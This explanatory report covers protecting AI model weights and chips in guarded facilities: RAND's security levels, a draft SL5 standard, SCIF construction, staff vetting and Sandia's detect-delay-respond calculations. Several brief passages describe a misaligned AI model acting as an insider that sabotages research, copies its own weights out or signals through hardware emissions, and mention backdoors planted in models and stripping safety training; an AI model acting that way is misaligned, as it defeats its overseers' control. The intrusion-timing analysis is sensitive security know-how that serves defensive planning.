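# Housing AI chips in military-grade or guarded facilities to protect model weights and hardware

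## What is being protected, from whom, and what counts as a guarded facility?

Some AI researchers and security specialists want the computers that train and run the most advanced AI models kept at sites protected like military or intelligence installations. The aim is to stop anyone from stealing the models and to keep the hardware working and out of hostile hands. States have long protected nuclear material and secret files this way, but an AI data centre is harder to seal off because AI companies make much of their money by serving customers over the internet.

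### The chips, the weights and the building

AI models run on AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors built for the calculations AI needs, such as data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). A large AI data centre holds many thousands of them in racks, with power, cooling and fast links between the machines. The model itself is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. The weights are stored on disk as a file. To answer a question, the accelerators load the weights into memory and combine them with the user's words. The weights and chips are therefore kept in the same building, and one set of guards can protect both, provided no copies of the weights are held elsewhere. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, noted that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she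 expected the practice to fade.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, gives the standard account of why the weights deserve special care. Making a leading model takes data, know-how and a lot of computing. RAND cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train, and reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that work and expense, but still needs computers to run the model. Running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

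The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which helps defenders because an unauthorised copy takes time to move and leaves traces that a watchful owner can spot. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's work to the research ideas behind a model. They found these much harder to contain, since they are held in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. Physical security at a data centre does little to protect them.

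### Four different harms

Copying the weights is the harm that gets most attention. It leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

Stealing the chips is an ordinary burglary of expensive equipment. RAND cites a data centre in Chicago where intruders incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. The owner knows at once what is missing. The thief gains computing power but not necessarily a model.

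An attacker might instead capture the whole site and keep it running. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Whoever captured an AI data centre would get the chips with their power and cooling, and perhaps a model already loaded. RAND judged that most states' forces could easily carry out such a takeover, but at enormous cost and with serious retaliation likely.

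A saboteur wrecks equipment, or quietly alters the model or its training data, without stealing anything. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's report, treats tampering as a separate harm and gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden backdoor for use in wartime. The backdoor would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it. Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes the main worry if China draws level with the United States, because a rival with equally good models has less to steal and more to gain from wrecking. Once AI systems do most AI research, she suggests, a developer knocked out for weeks might never catch up. That conclusion depends on progress being so fast that weeks decide the outcome; if progress is slower, the same attack would cause a very expensive outage from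 which the developer could recover.

The four harms require different defences. Encrypting the stored weights helps against copying but doesn't protect against a bomb. Guards can stop someone from stealing servers, but not from hacking into them remotely.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

The theft of model weights is harder to reverse than the theft of a chip or the seizure of a building, because every copy works as well as the original and whoever holds one can make more in minutes or hours. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that was then among the world's best. The incidents it cites involved Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

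The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, reports that Mistral published the weights of its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that passes data directly between users and that no single party controls. Anyone who downloads weights can run them on a private or rented machine, where the developer can see little of how they are used. The same would be true of stolen weights, and Thiergart points out that whoever has the weights can also undo the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

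Guarding weights therefore has all or nearly all of its value before the first theft. Protecting the original is pointless if the thief publishes the file, but if the thief is a state that keeps the copy to itself, the guards still keep everyone else out.

### What guards cannot touch

Guarding the building doesn't stop someone from asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, because a paying customer can send the request through the model's public service and the chips will process it like any other. Developers counter this kind of misuse with refusals, monitoring and account bans. RAND left it outside the scope of its report.

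The public service also lets a competitor imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this to leading American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies counted six companies, and the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The imitation may fall short of the original, but distillation is cheaper than a break-in, and physical security does not prevent it.

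A developer could close this route by shutting off outside customers. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at all under the strictest security. The case for isolation looks stronger for models that a company uses only internally. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, is mainly meant for such a company, one that is close to automating its own AI research and gains more from using the model for that research than from selling access to it.

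### Who might attack: RAND's two scales

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and gives each a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The resources in the table are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Level | Typical attacker (OC) | People, time and budget | Physical protection at the matching SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 | A cloud provider's normal data centre |
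| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Guards; entry only with authorisation; a log of visitors |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with less money and real access | Guards or locks at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | More guards and electronic surveillance; a log of all access; no personal devices near the weights |
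| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, plus decades of state infrastructure | Much heavier guarding; supervision of everyone inside; rigorous inspection of devices |

The steps between levels are uneven, and from OC4 to OC5 the workforce grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. RAND also words its claim about SL5 more cautiously, saying that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations of its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

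Guarding makes up a small part of each level. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, and most of the measures concern software, staff and suppliers. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so a data centre with an armed perimeter and careless password rules would still rate near the bottom. The scales measure only protection against theft or imitation of the weights, so a site could score well and still be easy to disable.

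RAND built the scales from interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The levels on both scales are best read as pooled judgement, useful mainly because everyone in the field now uses them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, reprinted both scales in 2026.

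On that scale, the leading companies are about halfway. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most had roughly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, and that the most advanced perhaps had a few SL4 measures. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But the dispute is about the exact level more than about whether a determined state could get in, since Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had already described state attackers with novel chains of software exploits, and sophisticated insiders, as out of scope for its current safeguards.

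Thiergart and colleagues also count the AI model itself as a potential insider, an adversary the scale does not include. A misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out of the building. Their draft contains no measures specific to this threat and relies on the overlap with defences against foreign states.

### Three things people mean by "guarded"

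A guarded facility is a site with controlled entry, barriers, alarms and a response force meant to stop trained intruders, whether the state or a company runs it. People who describe data centres as "military-grade" tend to confuse being guarded with two other properties, but a data centre can have any one of the three without the others.

A data centre on a military base may benefit from the base's outer fence and gate checks. But military ownership of the land does not determine how strong the building's walls are, how its technicians are vetted or who responds to an alarm. These protections need to be checked separately for each of the AI data centres now planned on American bases.

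A building can meet the construction standard for state secrets without being on a military site. In the United States, the most closely held intelligence belongs in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which can be a single room in an office block. A directive called ICD 705 sets the rules for building and running SCIFs, and these deal largely with covert entry, eavesdropping, and signals that leak from equipment as radio waves or sound. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues shows how a company might use the construction rules without government involvement. It adopts a subset of ICD 705, lets the company's own chief security officer approve the site, and replaces government clearances with private vetting. It also allows for connected offices in San Francisco.

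An armed response force consists of trained, armed people who can reach an intruder before the intruder finishes. It does not require a military base or a SCIF. Privately owned nuclear power stations in the United States, for example, keep armed responders on site. Such a force matters most against burglary and seizure, and does not help against a bribed engineer with a valid badge.

### Where the proposal came from

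RAND published an interim study in 2023 and the full report in 2024. It wrote for AI companies and did not cover government action, but said that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into a political demand in June 2024. His essay *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, called for air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, with physical security like that of the most secure military bases and a response team on site. He wanted the same protection for the computers that serve finished models as for those that train them, and he wanted all research staff to work in SCIFs. He argued that only a government has the legal power to vet employees intensively and to threaten leakers with prison. He reported one unnamed expert's estimate that even after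 an all-out private security effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made that its first priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the odds below 10%. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the expert reached this estimate. He also thought that the weights of 2024 were hardly worth stealing yet and that the urgent leak was of research ideas, but he wanted work on secure buildings to start at once because they take years.

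The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, took up the problem of lead times. Thiergart runs it with Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that houses it. Its participants include security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and former government officials. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to move into heavily fortified facilities now. Its first draft standard, dated March 2026, therefore concentrates on measures that companies can't add quickly, such as building construction and security features inside the chips.

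Nevo proposed a larger role for government. He wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against a top-priority state operation. His plan starts with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models without training them. It ends with full-scale centres that the government owns and operates through partnerships with companies, with the Defense Department responsible for physical security. The Task Force's draft leaves open whether companies can vet their own staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents, and therefore whether a purely private version can work.

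## How is a data centre built to the standard of a secret government site?

In a colocation data centre, several companies rent racks in the same hall and share power, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that more than nine in ten of the world's public data centres work this way, and that they provide about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American developer could be training a model inches away from machines rented by a Chinese company, which must obey China's intelligence laws.

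These buildings have keycard doors, cameras and entry logs, but a tenant has a valid keycard, and so does the contractor who comes to swap a failed server. Shah, a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman, a former government AI engineer, argue that such a person could hide spying equipment near a rival's rack, or replace a part with one altered to send data elsewhere, with far less effort than a complicated hack. They name no AI company that has lost data this way, so their argument relies on how easy the access is. They worry most about sites outside the United States, such as those in South-East Asia, where Chinese and American firms compete for the same scarce space and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are.

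*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes data centres where several customers each use part of the same accelerator. If the operator doesn't properly clear the chip's memory after one job, the next customer may be able to read what is left.

A US rule of January 2025 limited where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman consider the rule effectively abandoned, along with a 2024 proposal to make cloud providers check who was training AI on their machines. Even under the 2025 rule, another company's server might have stood in the next rack.

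### From locked doors to armed guards

RAND's physical requirements begin with this kind of building. A standard cloud provider's data centre satisfies them up to SL2.

At SL3 the developer has to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation uses, though a rival could still rent space in the same room. Every route from a public space to those machines must pass at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. The developer has to run the security itself or hire a high-end firm, because RAND doesn't accept the building's owner in that role. Guards look for intruders about once an hour, and someone searches the premises for hidden devices about once a month.

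RAND's SL4 rules out any cloud service that lacks at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. The machines must also be out of sight of windows and away from thin walls shared with strangers. Guards and electronic systems watch every way in, so that even two people acting together cannot reach the machines without further approval. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near them. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts, and can block the USB ports with epoxy resin.

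SL5 adds several armed guards at all times. Nobody may work on the system alone, however senior or trusted. Inspectors check every device about once a week for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. RAND also recommends physical protection for senior officials and anyone who handles sensitive material, because a spy agency can threaten them outside the building. Even if the model goes offline, engineers may not connect an outside device to find the fault.

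The last physical requirement at SL5 is protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI material. Top Secret is the highest general level of US classification, and SCI is the intelligence that is kept in SCIFs and requires special permission on top of a clearance. RAND refers readers to the construction rules for SCIFs for details and advises them to consult the government, but it doesn't ask for government accreditation.

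### Walking inward through an SL5 site

In their 2026 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues worked out what the SCIF rules could mean for a data centre. They divide a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Red Zones are hardened, and every machine with a network path to the weights or other protected secrets must be inside one. Machines in Black Zones have no such path. The same building can contain both.

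Someone approaching from outside would first meet a fence, then the building's entry controls, then a controlled area around the Red Zone. These outer layers make it more likely that somebody notices an intruder before he reaches the Red Zone's wall, but they don't have to stop a determined one. They also take up land, so the developer needs to consider them when choosing a site.

People enter the Red Zone through a vestibule, or mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. The second door stays shut until the first has closed and the person inside has passed more than one identity check. Sensors detect whether a second person has slipped in. The vestibule prevents tailgating, where someone walks in behind an employee, and makes it harder to use a borrowed badge. Thiergart and colleagues require one at every entrance and exit.

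The walls, floor and ceiling of the Red Zone must meet without gaps, because an intruder could climb over a partition that stops at a suspended ceiling or crawl under one that stops at a raised floor. The builder must also secure each opening for air ducts, power lines and fire-suppression pipes. This is probably harder in an AI data centre than in an office, because the chips need so much electricity and cooling. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block radio signals and the view. The walls must also muffle sound so that nobody outside can listen in.

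Sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the interior in case someone gets in another way. The draft takes its limits on response time from ICD 705. Guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm in "open storage", where secret material is accessible outside containers. They have 15 minutes in "closed storage", where staff lock the material in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty, because an intruder would still have to break into a container. Running servers can't be locked away like this, so a machine hall resembles open storage and the 5-minute limit seems to fit it. Whether 5 minutes is fast enough depends on how long the barriers can delay an intruder, which security engineers have to calculate for each site.

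The next protections deal with attackers who never enter the building. Chips give off faint radio waves, and their power use varies with the calculation. Someone with a sensitive receiver nearby, or a meter on the power line, may be able to infer some of what the machines are processing. TEMPEST protection counters this with radio shielding around the Red Zone and equipment that smooths the power supply. Thiergart and colleagues also ban wireless devices, so all equipment must use cables. Terabytes of weights would probably take too long to leak this way, but a short encryption key might not, and the key may be all a thief needs if they already have an encrypted copy of the weights.

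Cables are vulnerable where they leave the Red Zone. Those that carry traffic from machines with direct access to the weights must run through hardened conduit or alarmed carriers, so that anyone trying to tap the line has to break into the conduit or carrier, which takes time and may set off an alarm. Traffic between buildings is also encrypted.

The machines that process the most sensitive models also go in a shielded rack. It must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. The rack is a backup in case the room's shielding fails, and it also separates machines within the room. Thiergart and colleagues add a more speculative reason, that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions.

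The measures a developer needs depend on which attacks it expects. Thiergart and colleagues would apply one subset of ICD 705 against theft of weights and encryption keys, and a different one if the developer also fears sabotage, theft of research ideas or AI systems acting on their own. Soundproofing, for example, seems to matter more for offices where researchers talk than for a server hall full of fans. Thiergart and colleagues also think SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centres. Because the developer approves its own site, it could call a building SCIF-grade that no government inspector has seen.

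### Who may go in, and who checks them

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to the most sensitive models and the systems that protect them. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, must have a SenL-5 escort beside them throughout, and the site logs everything they do. At least two authorised people must be present in the zone at all times. In a shared commercial building, a supplier's technician might be left alone with the racks.

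Under the two-person rule, a spy on the staff has to recruit an accomplice or deceive the colleague beside him. Thiergart and colleagues also require two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, to approve operations on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. Two people can still conspire, so NIST's general catalogue of security controls, on which the draft builds, suggests rotating the duty to make that less likely.

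Escorts would be needed often, because hardware in the newest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Software can route work around a failed machine, but someone eventually has to go in and replace it.

The company investigates everyone before giving them this access. Every employee fills in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire for US government clearance applicants. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview the candidate and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 some restrictions continue after they leave the company.

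A private investigator can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. A government investigator can also consult police and intelligence files, and lying on the government's form is a crime. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest that companies may need classified government contracts, an information-sharing arrangement, or a new law.

The gap matters most when a foreign state has prepared the applicant in advance. RAND describes how capable intelligence services train people to be strong candidates before they apply for sensitive jobs. Many employers look for similar qualities, so a service can choose the target company later. Such an applicant may have an honest-looking history and excellent references, and only an intelligence agency might know of a reason to refuse them.

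Government vetting can also miss spies. RAND's examples of successful spies include Ana Montes, who worked for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, both of whom had passed government vetting. Watching people after they are hired may matter as much as the first check. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking material out, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

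### What the existing standards leave out

A developer who wants an established standard rather than a first draft has few options. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that has one owner and one tenant and only trains frontier models. The standards include the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit and several NIST frameworks. The foundation found many of their controls useful, but concluded that their designers did not have AI training in mind.

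Data centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaking emissions unless the site handles classified information, so a company could pass every commercial audit without any shielding.

Other gaps arise from the way training works. During long runs, the system regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model, so that engineers can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and the standards don't adequately cover who may read or change it. The accelerators also exchange enormous amounts of data inside the building, while the usual monitoring tools cover traffic entering and leaving it.

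The foundation also worries about management networks. Servers contain a small extra processor that lets administrators restart or repair them remotely, even when the main operating system is off. An attacker who takes over the network linking these processors could move from one machine to a whole cluster. Physical barriers don't help much against this attack unless the attacker has to enter the building to reach that network.

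Developers and data centre operators also lack shared terms for events such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a training run, which makes it hard to agree on who must be told and what to do next. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues used this approach in their draft the following month.

NIST is now working on the problem. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson published their draft in July 2026 as groundwork for future guidelines. They agree that AI data centres lack established standards, but they cover only the computing environment (machines, storage, networks and software). They leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. Those are the parts that make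 a site guarded, so a developer planning a guarded site today has to work from RAND's list, the SL5 draft and the SCIF rules.

### What the leading companies disclose

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this the leading AI companies have built. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, omits some material, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. That is sensible, but it also prevents the public from checking those protections. Anthropic gives the full version to all its full-time employees. RAND advises developers at SL4 and above to treat the details of how they protect their weights as sensitive, so whether it is wise to share the full version this widely depends on how much detail it contains.

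Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on model weight security, which it lists among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head of information security, but caution that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. Helping to write the standard also doesn't show that either company is building to it.

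The security reviews reported in December 2026 rated both companies' overall security at or just below SL3. If their buildings are at the same level, they have two locked doors or checkpoints on every route to the machines and regular sweeps for intruders. They would not necessarily have a separate room, armed guards or shielding.

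## How do guards and barriers turn minutes of delay into protection?

People with the right tools and enough time can get through almost any wall, so a guarded facility uses walls mainly to delay intruders until guards arrive. In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked out how to estimate whether the guards at a nuclear site would arrive in time.

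Security engineers call the approach "detect, delay, respond", and the usual textbook is Garcia's *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007). In her chapter *Access Delay*, Garcia explains that few sites can afford to post guards beside everything worth stealing, so something has to slow the intruder down after the alarm. Military engineers use the same method, and the US military's building criteria for electronic security, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), refer designers to her book for delay times.

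### The race starts at the alarm

The Sandia guide *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) compares the time an intruder needs with the time the defenders need to respond. The defenders' time starts at the first alarm. Somebody has to check that the alarm is real and tell the response force where to go, and then enough guards have to fetch their equipment and get there. The defence succeeds only if they arrive before the intruder finishes.

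Delaying an intruder helps guards respond only if the delay comes after the alarm. Suppose a steel door takes 10 minutes to cut through and the only sensor is on the far side. The door gives the guards no extra time, and wouldn't even if cutting took 10 hours, because they don't know anyone is there until the intruder is through. Whitehead and colleagues therefore count delay before detection as worthless, except that it may deter some attackers. They leave deterrence out of their calculations because it is nearly impossible to measure. According to Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Garcia also gives deterrence little weight.

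An alarm counts as detection only once a person has judged it to be real. Animals and bad weather set off outdoor sensors, and guards may stop taking alarms seriously if many are false. One remedy is to sound the alarm only when two different sensors trigger within, say, a minute of each other. If each sensor alone gives one nuisance alarm an hour, a formula from Whitehead and colleagues puts the combined rate at about one every 60 hours. But the pair misses more intruders than either sensor alone. If each sensor independently triggers on 90% of intruders, both trigger on only 81%.

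Patrols are a poor substitute for sensors. At SL3, RAND asks that guards look for intruders about once an hour. An hourly patrol has only about a 13% chance of passing an intruder who spends 8 minutes in one spot.

A designer decides where to place sensors by working backwards from the target along the intruder's route, adding up the time each obstacle would take, until the total just exceeds the guards' response time. Whitehead and colleagues call this point the critical detection point, and any alarm after it comes too late. They assume that a clever intruder moves stealthily until he reaches it and then rushes, since alarms no longer matter to him. Sensors are therefore most useful far from the target, and barriers close to it.

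The barriers also need to be about equally strong on every route into the building. Whitehead and colleagues give the example of an expensive vault door in a wall that hand tools could open in seconds. In an AI data centre, the weak spots might be the large openings for power and cooling.

### Putting numbers on the race

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, turned the race into a calculation that fitted on a programmable pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. It gives the probability that guards reach the intruder in time to interrupt him. For a route with one sensor, the formula in Bennett and Sasser's *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (1978) amounts to:

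P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(alarm communicated) × P(remaining delay exceeds response time)

The last factor is needed because neither time is fixed. A lock may take 2 minutes one night and 4 the next, and guards may be near or far away. EASI treats the two times as independent and normally distributed, meaning that each follows a bell curve. The difference between them then follows a bell curve too, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation, a measure of spread) is the sum of the two variances. This gives:

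P(remaining delay exceeds response time) = Φ((mean delay − mean response) / √(sum of the variances))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is one half, so if the guards' average response time equals the average remaining delay, they arrive in time for half of the alarms they receive.

A hypothetical site has a sensor on its outer wall that detects 90% of intruders, and the alarm reaches the guards 95% of the time. An intruder then needs 8 more minutes on average, while the guards take an average of 5 minutes to respond. The standard deviations are 30% of these means, or 2.4 minutes for the intruder and 1.5 minutes for the guards.

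z = (8 − 5) / √(2.4² + 1.5²) = 3 / 2.83 = 1.06

P(interruption) = 0.9 × 0.95 × Φ(1.06) = 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.855 = 0.73

If the guards take 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4.5, z is −7 / 5.1, or −1.37. The chance that they arrive in time after receiving an alarm, Φ(z), falls to 0.085. The probability of interruption falls to 0.07, about a tenth of its value with a 5-minute response. Even with the 5-minute response, guards arrive 3 minutes early on average but are too late for about one in seven of the alarms they receive.

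The table shows what some improvements would do.

| Change to the invented site | 5-minute response | 15-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| The wall sensor detects 99% of intruders | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 12 minutes of delay remain after the alarm | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 16 minutes of delay remain after the alarm | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| A fence sensor, 12 minutes from the goal, also detects 50% | 0.84 | 0.18 |

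Thicker walls soon stop helping if the guards are fast. The guards hear about only 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, of attacks, so the result can't rise above that however long the intruder takes. When the guards are slow, a better wall sensor helps little, and the site needs more time after the alarm. It can add stronger barriers or move the sensor outwards, so that the intruder meets more of the existing obstacles after the alarm.

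The last row uses the EASI rule for several sensors. The probability that the fence alarm leads to an interruption is 0.46 (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.96). The probability that the guards get no fence alarm is 0.525, and the wall sensor then gives them their original 0.73 chance, which adds 0.38. This is somewhat optimistic because the formula assumes that communication failures for the two alarms are independent, but a radio outage may stop both from reaching the guards.

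An example from Bennett and Sasser shows that even a good sensor adds little protection if it is placed too late in an intruder's path. A saboteur crosses a fence and a yard, then breaks through two locked doors. The door sensors each detect 97% of intruders, while the camera in the yard detects only 30%. Guards take 4 minutes on average to respond, and the probability that they interrupt the saboteur is 0.35. The inner door's alarm leaves them 6 seconds, and the outer door's alarm leaves 3.6 minutes, which is usually a little too short. If the camera detected 80% of intruders, the probability of interruption would rise to 0.75. Halving the response time instead would raise it to 0.91, because the outer door's alarm would then come early enough.

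### Who is attacking, and do the guards win?

EASI assumes that the guards who arrive can at least delay the attackers until reinforcements come. Engineers calculate the site's overall effectiveness by multiplying the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralisation, the chance that the guards then kill, capture or drive off the attackers. If that chance is 0.9, the invented site with the 5-minute response has an overall effectiveness of 0.73 × 0.9, or about 0.66.

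This second probability is hard to estimate, and Whitehead and colleagues say there is no accepted standard method for calculating it. Planners estimate it with expert judgement, map exercises, computer simulations and mock attacks. In the manual's simplest illustration, one guard and one attacker fire at the same moment, each with a 50% chance of hitting, and they fire again if both miss. The defence wins two-thirds of these fights, because a fight in which both die also counts as a win for the defence.

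Protection also depends on how many responders come and how far they have to travel. In one sample schedule from the manual, a five-person response team arrives 3 minutes after the alarm and the local police arrive after 30. If the invented site relied on police who took 30 minutes, its probability of interruption would be below 1%.

All these figures depend on who the attackers are. Nuclear regulators define them in a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes it as a set of adversary characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms and tactics. Power plants must defend against sabotage, and two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium must also defend against theft. In its 2018 guide, the International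 Atomic Energy Agency recommends a design basis threat for targets where sabotage could have the most serious consequences.

The nearest equivalent for AI is RAND's scale of operational capacity, which measures an attack in staff, months and dollars, but a barrier designer needs to know how many intruders to expect and what tools they will carry. An OC5 operation with 1,000 specialists might send a commando team, or it might work entirely through hackers and a bribed engineer. Without a more concrete description of the attackers, two companies could both call their sites safe against trained intruders and mean very different things.

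If the attackers work twice as fast as assumed, leaving 4 minutes instead of 8, the invented site's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.26. Bennett and Sasser leave the user to supply realistic inputs. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, also at Sandia, criticise the traditional practice of adding up task times with little regard to uncertainty. A probability given to two decimal places can therefore look more certain than it is. EASI seems more reliable for comparing two designs under the same assumptions than for estimating how safe either one is.

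### Getting in and getting out

Whitehead and colleagues treat sabotage as a harder case than theft for a power plant's defenders, because a saboteur may need only to get in and destroy the target, while a thief also has to get back out through the same layers. Guards who arrive late for a theft can still surround the building and catch the thief as he leaves, but they have to stop a saboteur before he reaches the target.

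Bennett and Sasser also work through a theft of nuclear material in which the probability of interruption is 0.91. The thief's route includes 3.5 minutes for taking the material and leaving. If the route ended once the inner door was open, as a saboteur's might, the same inputs would give a probability of about 0.85. The difference between the two probabilities would be larger at a site that took less time to enter.

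Stealing chips is much like stealing nuclear material. Thieves need time to remove heavy equipment and a vehicle to take it away, so the guards have a second chance to stop them before they leave.

For a reactor, planners identify target sets, which are combinations of equipment that an attacker would have to disable completely to damage the core, so destroying only part of a set is not enough. In a data centre, an attacker destroys chips one rack at a time, so guards who arrive halfway through can still save the rest. However, losing one critical part of the power or cooling system could stop many machines at once. A developer who followed only the SL5 draft's measures against theft might leave vital cooling equipment outside the hardened Red Zone.

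### Drives, keys and planted devices

The weights themselves are harder to classify. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, points out that nobody could memorise them. Copying 2 terabytes at a gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, which would give guards plenty of time if something had raised an alarm. But a thief who can remove a drive that already holds the weights doesn't need to copy them.

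Encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive only as long as the key stays secret. If an accomplice outside already has the encrypted file, the theft is complete as soon as the thief sends out the key. Guards would then have to stop the thief on the way in, as they would a saboteur, because searching people at the exit can catch stolen drives but can't recall a message that has already been sent.

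A planted device doesn't have to leave the building. The person who installs it is finished once it is in place, and a technician who fits it during an ordinary repair may set off no alarm. If the device needs days or weeks to do its work, defenders get another chance to catch it. RAND's SL5 calls for inspectors to check every device about once a week, which detects tampering slowly. A device that is planted at a random time and needs one day has about a six-in-seven chance of finishing before the next inspection. If it needs a month, inspectors will have about four chances to find it.

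### The intruder with a badge

In EASI, an outsider's path starts at the perimeter fence and an insider's starts at a secure area inside the building (Sasser, 1978, *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*), so the fence and outer sensors neither detect nor delay the insider. If the chance of detection at the invented site drops from 0.9 to 0.1 as a result, the estimated chance of interrupting the attack falls from 0.73 to 0.08 with the guards still 5 minutes away, and hiring more of them would barely help.

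Whitehead and colleagues suggest using the two-person rule to detect wrongdoing, since a colleague who must always be present may notice it. That colleague would need a reliable way to raise the alarm and, in an AI data centre, enough technical knowledge to recognise a harmful action, which may look just like maintenance.

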